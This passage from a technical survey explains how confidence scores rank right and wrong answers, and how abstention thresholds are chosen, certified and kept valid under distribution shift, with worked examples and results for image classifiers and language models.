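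The likelihood ratio of a confidence score is the slope of its segment of the ROC curve. Multiplying that slope by the overall odds of a right answer gives the odds of a right answer at that score. For the graded system's answers at 95% confidence, the slope is 2 and the overall odds are 600 to 400, so the odds at that score are 3 to 1, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy and likelihood ratio rise together, so a threshold on a monotonic score is a Neyman–Pearson test.

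The lemma is useful to someone who has a limit on total errors rather than a fixed penalty for each one. If they can tolerate 70 wrong answers, no rule based on the graded system's score can be expected to release more than 330 right ones. If they can tolerate 110, they should also release a random half of the answers given at 90% confidence, which adds about 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* that when the aim is accuracy, the same ordering is best however many answers are released, with all the right answers ahead of all the wrong ones. But if the released answers should be well calibrated, which ones to keep depends on how many must be kept. The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a system states 70% confidence for two groups of answers, one right 70% of the time and the other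 99%. Withholding the second group improves the calibration of the remaining answers but lowers their accuracy. With $c = 2$, this gives up answers worth 0.97 points each and keeps answers worth 0.1. Zollo and colleagues consider such a trade acceptable where people use the probabilities themselves to decide, as in medical diagnosis.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

Real scores don't put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot measure the resulting loss as a gap in selective accuracy. With a perfect ordering, a system with overall accuracy $a$ would release only right answers until they ran out, so its selective accuracy at coverage $k$ would be 1 for $k \le a$ and $a/k$ after that. The gap $\Delta(k)$ is this ideal minus the system's real selective accuracy at the same coverage. At 40% coverage, the graded system reaches 82.5%, so its gap is 17.5 points. The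 flat system can only choose at random, so its gap is 40 points.

They then bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(k) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term is for noise in the correct answers themselves, such as images that even careful people label differently. The approximation term covers the limits of the model, the statistical term covers chance variation in a finite test set, and the last term covers imperfect training and changes in the population of cases. The ranking term is the one that concerns the order of the scores:

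$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{best } k] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{chosen } k]$$

Here $\eta$ is an answer's true chance of being right. The formula takes the share $k$ of answers with the highest $\eta$ and the share $k$ that the score selects, and compares their average $\eta$. It is zero when the score ranks individual answers in order of $\eta$.

The bound can fail as printed. Suppose the true answer is "yes" 30% of the time, whatever the input, and a classifier always answers "yes". At 30% coverage its gap is 70 points, but the Bayes term is 30 points and the approximation and ranking terms are zero. The error is in the approximation term, which compares the chance that the classifier is right with the chance that the true answer is "yes". Both are 30% here. If the term instead compared the classifier's accuracy with that of the best possible classifier,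 which would always answer "no" and be right 70% of the time, it would be 40 points and the bound would hold.

The ranking term still applies despite this problem, because the gap is exactly the sum of the ranking term and the shortfall that would remain if the answers were ordered by their true chances. The split again depends on what "true chance" means. If all the graded system's answers at a given level have the same true chance, its ranking term is zero, and reordering the answers could not remove any of the 17.5 points. If every answer's true chance is 1 or 0, the ranking term accounts for the whole gap.

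### Better calibration with the same ordering

A strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change which answers are released at any coverage, so it can't change the gap. Rabanser and Papernot tested how far this holds for temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, which divides all of a model's logits by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and trained a small convolutional network and two larger image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50.

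*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares a baseline, which uses the highest class probability as its score, with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training, and the ensemble averages five separately trained networks. The results are averaged over five runs. "Gap" is the area between the ideal curve and the actual one across all coverages, and ECE is in percentage points.

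| Method | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 | 14.2 | 0.033 | 5.2 | 0.031 | 6.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.8 | 0.033 | 4.5 | 0.032 | 5.0 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 11.6 | 0.028 | 3.4 | 0.028 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 1.9 | 0.026 | 2.6 | 0.026 | 3.0 |

For comparison, the graded system's area is 0.130 and the flat system's is 0.306.

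The small network gives the clearest result. Temperature scaling removed almost all of its calibration error but barely changed its gap. This is a fair test of the ordering because temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so the answers and their accuracy stay the same. The ensemble's smaller gap is harder to interpret because averaging several networks usually makes the answers more accurate as well, and a very accurate system tends to have a smaller gap because it makes fewer errors. A score with no information has a gap of 0.31 at 60% accuracy but only 0.05 at 95%.

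Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on language models, using Google's open Gemma 3 and the probability of the first answer token. On the 4-billion-parameter version, temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. On a broad set of exam questions, the same model's area was 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest. Much of that difference may reflect accuracy, for the same reason.

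A further experiment tested whether a second network could predict a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence could. The second network received the classifier's internal features, so any advantage would mean that the features contained information the confidence score lacked. On CIFAR-100, the advantage grew during training for the plain and temperature-scaled scores and stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and ensembles. Rabanser and Papernot read the advantage as a measure of ranking error, but they calculated it from squared errors, which also penalise overconfidence. A second network that learned only the accuracy of each of the graded system's five levels would have an advantage of 0.084 without reordering any answers.

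### When recalibration does change the order

Other researchers have found that recalibration affects which answers to release. Rabanser and Papernot cite Fei Zhu and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that recalibration can make abstention worse, and Ido Galil and colleagues, who found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve abstention. Both results are compatible with the argument above, because many recalibration methods are not strictly increasing functions of the score.

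With two classes, temperature scaling is. The confidence score is then $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two logits, so a larger difference means a higher score at any temperature. With three or more classes, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three:

| Logits | Score at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 3$ |
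|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first answer has two moderately unlikely alternatives, and a higher temperature makes both more likely relative to the answer. The second has one alternative that is already almost as likely as the answer, so a higher temperature can raise it only slightly relative to the answer, and another that is very unlikely. The order of the two answers reverses at a temperature of about 1.7.

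Two answers trade places if their scores cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen $T$, which need not be rare. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs because the two scores have to be equal at some exact temperature, but that reasoning seems too strong. The CIFAR-100 table is better evidence that the effect is usually small, since temperature scaling changed the gap there by at most 0.001.

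Methods that make more use of the other logits can achieve larger improvements. *On selective classification under distribution shift* reports considerable gains across 84 image classifiers from dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the score. This requires no retraining, but the new score ranks predictions differently, so the gains don't contradict the claim that rescaling the old score changes nothing.

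Recalibration can also destroy part of the order. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, so answers in the same bin become tied. Suppose someone puts the graded system's top three levels into one bin and the bottom two into another. The new scores are 75% and 37.5%, and both are perfectly calibrated. But a user can no longer separate the answers at 95% confidence from those at 90%, so with $c = 2$ the best possible total drops from 190 points to 150. Putting every level into a single bin would turn the graded system into the flat one.

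The same trade-off appears in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), which compared recalibration methods on image and text classifiers. Binning gave the best calibration overall. For the ResNet models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, an improved version of binning cut the average ECE from 15.3 points to 0.55, while temperature scaling with the same improvement cut it to 1.9. But for ranking predictions, the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores.

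Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration are more flexible methods that adjust the classes separately, so the number of parameters grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, they can fit the quirks of the calibration data and do worse on new cases. Rabanser lists both in his thesis among the ways to improve the ordering, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against them in their paper, citing evidence that they lower AUROC.

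### When the population changes

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most methods for deciding when to abstain assume that the cases in use resemble those in training. If they don't, accuracy at each score may change, and a threshold that was right for the old cases may be too low or too high for the new ones. The order of the scores may change too, and then moving the threshold won't fully solve the problem.

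Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers under three kinds of change in the data. They trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points, then sheared, rotated or shifted the test points. They tested an image classifier on photographs degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and digital noise, at increasing levels of severity. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital not represented in its training data. In all three settings the gap to a perfect ordering widened, and it was wider for more severe corruption. Lower accuracy alone would widen the gap somewhat, so we can't tell from these results how much the ordering itself deteriorated. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the gaps, because they are differences in selective accuracy at equal coverage.

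## Choosing the threshold and keeping it valid

If a score is correctly ordered, some threshold on it does as well as any other rule based on that score, but the order alone isn't enough to locate that threshold. If the graded system reported only ranks from 1 to 5, a user would know that rank 5 answers are the most reliable, but not whether they are right 90% of the time or 9%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a score that ranks errors well doesn't by itself guarantee the error rate of the answers selected with it. Choosing the threshold therefore requires something besides the ranking, such as a limit on how many answers to release, a set of cases with known outcomes, or feedback once the system is in use.

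### Acting on a fixed number of cases

The simplest way to choose a threshold is by how many cases the user can handle. A mathematician with time for 20 conjectures can take the 20 with the highest scores, and a company whose staff can check 600 answers a day can send them the 600 with the lowest scores and release the rest. The threshold is the score of the last case selected. If cases arrive one at a time, the user can estimate the threshold from recent scores. This method requires neither probabilities nor known outcomes. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) treats coverage, the share of cases that receive a prediction, as a constraint of this kind. For example, the user may ask for predictions on at least 80% of cases, and moving a threshold on the score is the usual way to adjust coverage.

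However, a budget does not limit the number of errors. With a budget of 400, the graded system releases 70 wrong answers, while the flat system has to choose at random and releases about 160. Doubling the graded system's budget to 800 raises its errors to 260.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

To promise an error rate, a user needs cases with known outcomes, called labelled cases. Suppose the user has fixed a threshold and wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the answers above it are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in $m$ answers would be $0.95^m$. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so the user needs 59 answers without an error. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two raise it to 124. For a limit of 1%, the user needs 299 error-free answers.

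Only answers above the threshold count towards these numbers. If a fifth of all answers pass, a user who picks cases at random has to label about 295 to get 59 that count. Smaller samples can still help choose a threshold (Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions), but they can't certify a low error rate. Even if all 20 answers were right, the true error rate could be as high as 14% at the same level of confidence.

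This arithmetic also assumes that the user chose the threshold before looking at the labels. Someone who tries 50 thresholds and keeps the lowest one that looks safe will tend to pick one that, by chance, looks safer in the sample than it is. Statisticians have developed several search methods that account for this.

### Guaranteed risk and Learn then Test

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, find the threshold by binary search. Their algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the cases that pass and computes the highest error rate that is still plausible given that count. If this bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. With 1,000 labelled cases the search takes ten steps, and each step gets a tenth of the permitted chance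 of failure so that all ten bounds hold together with the promised confidence. As a result, guaranteeing a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes 104 error-free answers instead of 59.

The method works with any score because the bound depends only on how many of the passing answers are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the score only needs to rank answers coherently, not give real probabilities. They also warn that if the score ranks answers badly, the bound can end up far from the target. The bound would still hold, but the user might not get the error rate they asked for.

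One test of the algorithm used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network that was right 93.5% of the time. The algorithm used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate at or below 1%, with 99.9% confidence. On new images, the network answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the search into a series of hypothesis tests:

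1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled cases.
2. For each threshold, compute a p-value, here the chance of seeing so few errors among the passing cases if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Go from the strictest threshold to the laxest, stop at the first p-value above the permitted chance of failure $\delta$, and use the last threshold that passed.

This version doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the tests. It can certify a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

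Suppose the graded system's 1,000 answers are the labelled cases, the limit is a 20% error rate and $\delta$ is 10%. At the 99% threshold, 20 of 200 answers are wrong, and the p-value is below 0.001. At the 95% threshold, 70 of 400 (17.5%) are wrong. This is under the limit, but the p-value is about 0.12, which is above $\delta$, so the procedure stops and keeps the 99% threshold. It releases 200 answers, although 400 would have been acceptable. With 10,000 labelled cases in the same proportions, the 95% threshold would pass easily.

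A poor ordering makes the procedure less useful but not invalid. The inverted system has an error rate of 40% at its 99% threshold and 22.5% at its 95% threshold. With a limit of 25%, the first test fails, so the procedure stops and certifies nothing, even though the 95% threshold meets the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points when the order is doubtful and dividing $\delta$ among them.

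Both methods assume that the labelled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes Learn then Test as controlling risk regardless of the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. This guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as it is the same for the labelled and future cases.

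Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used similar binomial bounds on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict whether the court had found a violation, as it had in about 90% of them. Saka set a separate threshold for each of the two possible predictions, aiming for 95% accuracy, and repeated the test on 200 random splits of the cases. The system decided 14% of cases by itself, with 96.8% accuracy. The error rate for violations exceeded the limit in 1.5% of the splits, well within the permitted 5%, but the error rate for the rarer outcome, no violation, exceeded it in 46%.

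Saka attributes these failures to the small number of cases without a violation. But with too few cases, a valid bound should make the system abstain rather than break the limit almost half the time. The search may have picked thresholds that met the limit only by chance, or the test halves may have contained too few cases without a violation to measure a 5% error rate.

### Conformal risk control

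Conformal prediction is a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It derives guarantees from how a new case ranks among labelled ones, with no assumptions about the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss can be 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled cases, the user picks the lowest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

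$$\frac{W(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $W(\tau)$ is the number of wrong answers with scores at or above $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it were an error. The method assumes only that the labelled cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It works for any score because raising the threshold can turn a released error into an abstention but never the reverse.

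For the graded system with 1,000 labelled cases and a limit of 10%, the formula allows up to 99 errors. The 95% threshold produces 70 errors and the 90% threshold produces 150, so the user picks 95%. This guarantees that the next case has at most a 10% chance of being both released and wrong. It doesn't limit the error rate among released answers, which is 17.5% here, so a system that released one answer in ten and got them all wrong would also satisfy the guarantee.

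The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled cases. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that breaks the limit, and the method doesn't bound how often this happens. The two earlier methods do, which is one reason they are more conservative.

The error rate among released answers needs a different method because it can rise with the threshold, as it does from 22.5% to 40% in the inverted system. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their formula can miss the limit by almost any amount for losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such losses. The user picks the lowest threshold at which the labelled cases meet the limit, then allows for the error rate exceeding it by an amount that depends on how far the threshold would move if one labelled case were removed. When the score ranks answers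 reasonably well, the error rate tends to cross the limit at a single clear point, so removing one case hardly moves the threshold.

In a test with 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated allowance was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without the allowance and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative on the same data. *LEC* (2025) also limits the expected error among accepted answers instead of using a worst-case bound, and its error rates stayed below the limit on several sets of questions about text and images.

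### An error limit is not a break-even point

All these methods can meet an error limit, but a threshold that meets the limit may not earn the most points. With $c = 2$ the break-even probability is 66.7%, so a user might ask for an error rate of at most 33.3% among the released answers. The graded system meets that limit even with a threshold of 80%, where 260 of 800 released answers (32.5%) are wrong. Yet this threshold earns only 20 points, compared with 190 for a threshold of 95%. The answers at 90% and 80% confidence lose points, but the more accurate answers above them keep the average error rate within the limit.

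A user who knows the penalty for an error should look at the accuracy of the answers just above the threshold. In practice, this means adding up the points for each candidate threshold on labelled cases and choosing the threshold with the highest total. This method does not guarantee an error rate, and the highest total will somewhat overestimate performance on new cases, especially if the sample is small.

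In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold with a similar sweep, weighing coverage against predictive performance. Language models judged from written descriptions whether lung nodules were malignant, and the system passed uncertain cases to a specialist image classifier. The system settled 76.5% of cases without the classifier.

Recalibration in this system uses a strictly increasing map, which keeps the order of cases by risk of cancer but can change their order by certainty. The rule defers cases whose probability of cancer is close to 50%. If recalibration lowers all the probabilities, some cases that were near 50% move away from it and others take their place. Islam and colleagues also prove that the system stays close to the best possible deferral rule when its calibration error is small. But good decisions are also possible with poor calibration, as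 the graded system shows with its threshold of 95%.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

A user who learns the outcomes of released answers can keep adjusting the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for doing this with prediction sets, which are ranges or lists meant to contain the true answer. Applied to abstention, the rule is

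$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \gamma\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the system released a wrong answer in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. An error raises the threshold, and every other round lowers it a little. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it takes 19 rounds without an error to undo the effect of one error. A larger step adapts faster to change but makes the threshold swing more.

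For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses equals $\alpha$ for any sequence of data, even if the population keeps changing. The guarantee takes time to become useful because, with their settings, the share could still be up to 18 percentage points from $\alpha$ after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000.

The abstention version gives a similar guarantee in one direction. If the threshold rises above every possible score, the system releases nothing and makes no errors, so the threshold comes down again. It can therefore never rise far beyond the top of the scale. For scores between 0 and 1, adding up the steps over $T$ rounds gives

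$$\text{share of rounds with a released error} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{1 - \tau_1 + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

With a starting threshold of 0.95 and a step size of 0.005, the share can exceed $\alpha$ by at most 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. It may stay well below $\alpha$ if the system is more accurate than it needs to be.

This rate counts all rounds, including those in which the system abstained. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a system that releases only a tenth of its answers could get half of the released answers wrong and still meet the guarantee. The rate is also an average over time, so a long run of good results can offset a bad month. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the online guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one for this reason.

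Gibbs and Candès tested their rule on forecasts of share price volatility for 12 companies, aiming to cover the true value 90% of the time. They show four companies where a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage lender Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule stayed close to the target for all 12.

If the system updates the threshold only after released answers, so that it tracks the error rate among them, a few early errors could push the threshold above every score. The system would then release nothing and receive no more feedback, so the threshold would never come down. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) aims to control the error rate among the answers a language model gives, using only partial feedback from users. Its algorithm draws an abstention rule at random in each round and updates the odds of each rule as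 feedback arrives. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts thresholds to control the share of selections that are false, and allows for outcomes that arrive late or only for some decisions.

### Choosing a threshold without labels

Sometimes a user has no labelled cases at all, only a rough idea of how far the scores might be off. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask which threshold is safest then. They define regret as the value lost by using one threshold instead of the best one in hindsight, and look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Let $t$ be the break-even probability and $\alpha$ the largest possible gap between stated confidence and accuracy at any level. If $t$ is at least 50% and $\alpha$ is at most 50%, the answer is

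$$\tau = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } t \le 1 - \alpha \\ 2t - (1 - \alpha) & \text{if } 1 - \alpha < t < 1 - \alpha/2 \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 1 - \alpha/2 \end{cases}$$

The system releases answers with scores above $\tau$, so it releases nothing when $\tau = 1$. The threshold differs from the break-even probability only when errors are very harmful or the scores could be far off. For example, if the break-even probability is 90% and the scores could be off by 15 points, the threshold rises to 95%. With $c = 2$, the threshold differs from the break-even probability only if the scores could be off by more than 33.3 points.

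In the graded system the largest gap is 40 points, which gives a threshold of 73.3%. The system then releases everything except the answers at 70% confidence and earns 20 points. Taking the scores literally would lose 200 points, while labelled cases would make it possible to earn 190. The rule has to allow for both underconfidence and overconfidence, but someone who knew that the system was overconfident could set a higher threshold.

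A bound on the average gap helps even less in this case. Rothblum and Yona derive a second rule for users who know only the ECE. The graded system's ECE of 26.8 percentage points is too small to move that rule's threshold from 66.7%, so the user would lose the full 200 points.

Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was less well calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. For some costs, applying the break-even threshold to these patients was worse than not using the model. The ECE-based rule, with an assumed error of 20 points, effectively removed this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming a large error made the decisions too cautious and reduced their value.

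### Predicting what a threshold will cost

A user may also want to predict how well a threshold will perform before using it. If the graded system's scores are taken at face value, the 400 answers at 95% confidence or higher have an average 97% chance of being right, and releasing them should earn 364 points with $c = 2$, but they actually earn 190. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, identify how much calibration is needed to make such predictions accurate.

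Sahoo and colleagues study forecasts of a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each forecast is a full probability distribution, and the hospital schedules a new patient if the current one is likely enough to leave by a certain day. Under the usual standard of average calibration, the true value should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. Threshold calibration requires this to hold separately for the cases on each side of any threshold the hospital might use. Sahoo and colleagues prove that forecasts correctly predict the average loss of every threshold decision if and only if they are threshold-calibrated. Threshold calibration is stricter than average calibration but less strict than distribution calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right separately for every distribution the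 forecaster can issue.

Their algorithm for achieving it needs past cases with known outcomes. It finds the threshold where the forecasts have the largest error, recalibrates the cases on each side, and repeats until the error is small at every threshold.

For scores that give the probability of being right, the equivalent condition is that average confidence matches accuracy on each side of the threshold. Requiring this at every possible threshold amounts to ordinary calibration, because comparing neighbouring thresholds isolates the answers at each confidence level. For a single threshold, one confidence value for each side is enough. A user of the graded system could assign 82.5% to every answer above the 95% threshold and 45% to every answer below it, and would correctly predict 190 points. This kind of calibration makes the result predictable but not necessarily good, as the flat system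 shows.

### How a threshold goes stale

A threshold can stop being suitable even when the scores still rank answers as well as before. Suppose the graded system starts to receive harder questions, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. The distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong answers, and only the proportion of right to wrong answers changes.

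| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy before | Accuracy now | Points now, with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 | 120 | 90% | 80% | **+60** |
| 95% | 175 | 100 | 75% | 57% | +10 |
| 90% | 200 | 80 | 60% | 40% | −150 |
| 80% | 225 | 60 | 45% | 27% | −420 |
| 70% | 250 | 40 | 30% | 16% | −800 |

The AUROC is still 0.75, because it depends only on the two distributions, and accuracy still falls at every step down the table. But answers at 95% confidence are now right only 57% of the time, below the break-even probability of 66.7%. The old threshold of 95% earns 10 points, while a threshold of 99% would earn 60.

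Any error limit certified before the change is no longer valid. The error rate above the 95% threshold has risen from 17.5% to 32%. A budget of 400 answers has an even higher error rate, because it now includes answers at 90% confidence. About 150 of the 400 are wrong, up from 70.

In Saka's court cases, a wrong base rate harmed the scores more than their order. One version of the system combined Claude Opus 4.8's scores for individual paragraphs using a formula that assumed a violation in 90% of cases, but only half of the test cases had one. The ECE was 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the model's own probabilities, while the AUROC was almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.83. Saka attributes the higher ECE to the wrong base rate.

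### Detecting and correcting the change

If only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed, the user can correct the threshold without new labels. The odds of a right answer at each confidence level change by the same factor as the overall odds. In the example, the overall odds fall from 3:2 to 2:3, which is a factor of 0.44. At 95% confidence, the odds therefore fall from 3:1 to 1.33:1, which gives the 57% in the table.

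You can estimate the new overall accuracy from the scores. Before the change, 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones had a score of 99%. If those rates still hold and 15% of all the new answers have that score, overall accuracy must be 40%, since 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were outside its scope. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, an old threshold policy was right in only 75.3% of the cases it accepted. Reweighting the labelled data to match the new mix restored accuracy on accepted cases to 93.5%, at a coverage of 45.5%. Using an estimate of the new mix gave higher coverage but lower accuracy.

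The correction fails if answers with the same score have become less accurate. Suppose the graded system still gives 200 answers at each level, but accuracy is 20 percentage points lower at every level, from 70% at the top to 10% at the bottom. Overall accuracy is again 40%, and the AUROC is still exactly 0.75. The old threshold now loses 50 points, while a threshold of 99% would earn 20. The distribution of scores hasn't changed, so checking the scores alone couldn't reveal the problem.

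This limits some common remedies. Rabanser and Papernot recommend using statistical tests to compare new inputs with old ones, and reweighting the old cases to resemble the new. Fisch and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. Such tests can therefore raise false alarms and miss real failures.

Thresholds certified on one population have had mixed results on others. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certified thresholds for two language models at an error limit of 10% and tested them in nine changed environments, with three training runs per model. The error rate exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests for one model and 3 of 27 for the other. Since the certificates allowed a 10% chance of failure, two or three failures in 27 would be unsurprising even if the environments had not changed. Adding a monitor to detect shifts gave no clear benefit,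 as the models then had 4 and 6 failures.

*VX-One* (2026) found a clearer failure in network intrusion detection, where the same threshold almost never made the system abstain on some data. It concluded that "a portable threshold does not exist". Part of the problem was that the scores became uninformative on unfamiliar attacks, which a new threshold cannot fix.

When the accuracy at a given score changes, the user needs new labels to recalibrate. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating restored accuracy to 91.3% after a mild change but roughly halved coverage. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring had only an 11.3% chance of detecting, within 2,000 checks, a change half as severe as the mild one.

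Large changes are much easier to detect. In the example where overall accuracy falls to 40% because the mix of right and wrong answers changes, a user who checked 100 released answers would expect 17 or 18 errors but find about 32.

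## How well language models rank their own answers

A confidence threshold is useful only to the extent that a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues measured this in 2024 for 14 chat models, ranging from Falcon 7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They used 21,407 multiple-choice questions from five standard collections, covering school science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. The models had to reply with only a letter, and the score was the probability the model assigned to that letter. Each model answered two wordings of every question, for a total of almost 600,000 answers.

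Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. But the more accurate models were generally better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely above chance, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.83. The raw logit of the chosen letter isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated, but it also ranked the better models' answers well above chance.

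Plaut and colleagues concluded that models should get better at ranking their answers as they become more capable, but not better calibrated. Part of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is the effect that psychologists correct for with meta-d′. The correlation also depends heavily on the most and least accurate models. Among the eight of the 14 models that got between 52% and 69% of the questions right, it is about −0.1. Restricting the range usually weakens a correlation, but these eight still differ a lot in AUROC. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model SOLAR 10.7B both got 67% right, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.60.

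### Abstaining with a threshold from 20 questions

Plaut and colleagues also let the models abstain and scored them by the same rule as the graded system, with $c$ points lost for each error. For each model, they used the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions. The table gives the results for seven models in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | $c=1$: answer all | $c=1$: threshold | $c=2$: answer all | $c=2$: threshold |
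|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 34.4 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

With $c = 2$, the break-even probability is 66.7%. This is just below the accuracy of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR, so either model would score barely above zero by answering every question. The threshold adds 25 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8 for SOLAR, whose confidence scores separate right from wrong answers less well.

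The largest gains, such as Falcon 7B's 110 points, are less impressive than they look because a model can score 0 by never answering. With $c = 2$, five of the 14 models still scored slightly below zero using a threshold chosen from 20 questions, so they would have done better not answering at all.

### Whether the prediction held

Outside researchers can't simply rerun this test on the best current models, because developers now withhold most token probabilities. *Chinese Decision* (2026) provides a partial test using three small models from one family, built to choose among options in a single pass. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, had a higher ECE than the others but was the best at deciding when to defer. When each model abstained on the least confident fifth of its decisions, accuracy on the rest was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%, from the smallest model to the largest.

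Plaut and colleagues predicted this pattern. *Chinese Decision* adds that the larger models are not only more accurate but also better at ranking their errors, because the area between the ideal and actual curves shrank from 1.89 to 1.48 percentage points. However, higher accuracy may account for some of this improvement, as with Rabanser and Papernot's ensembles.

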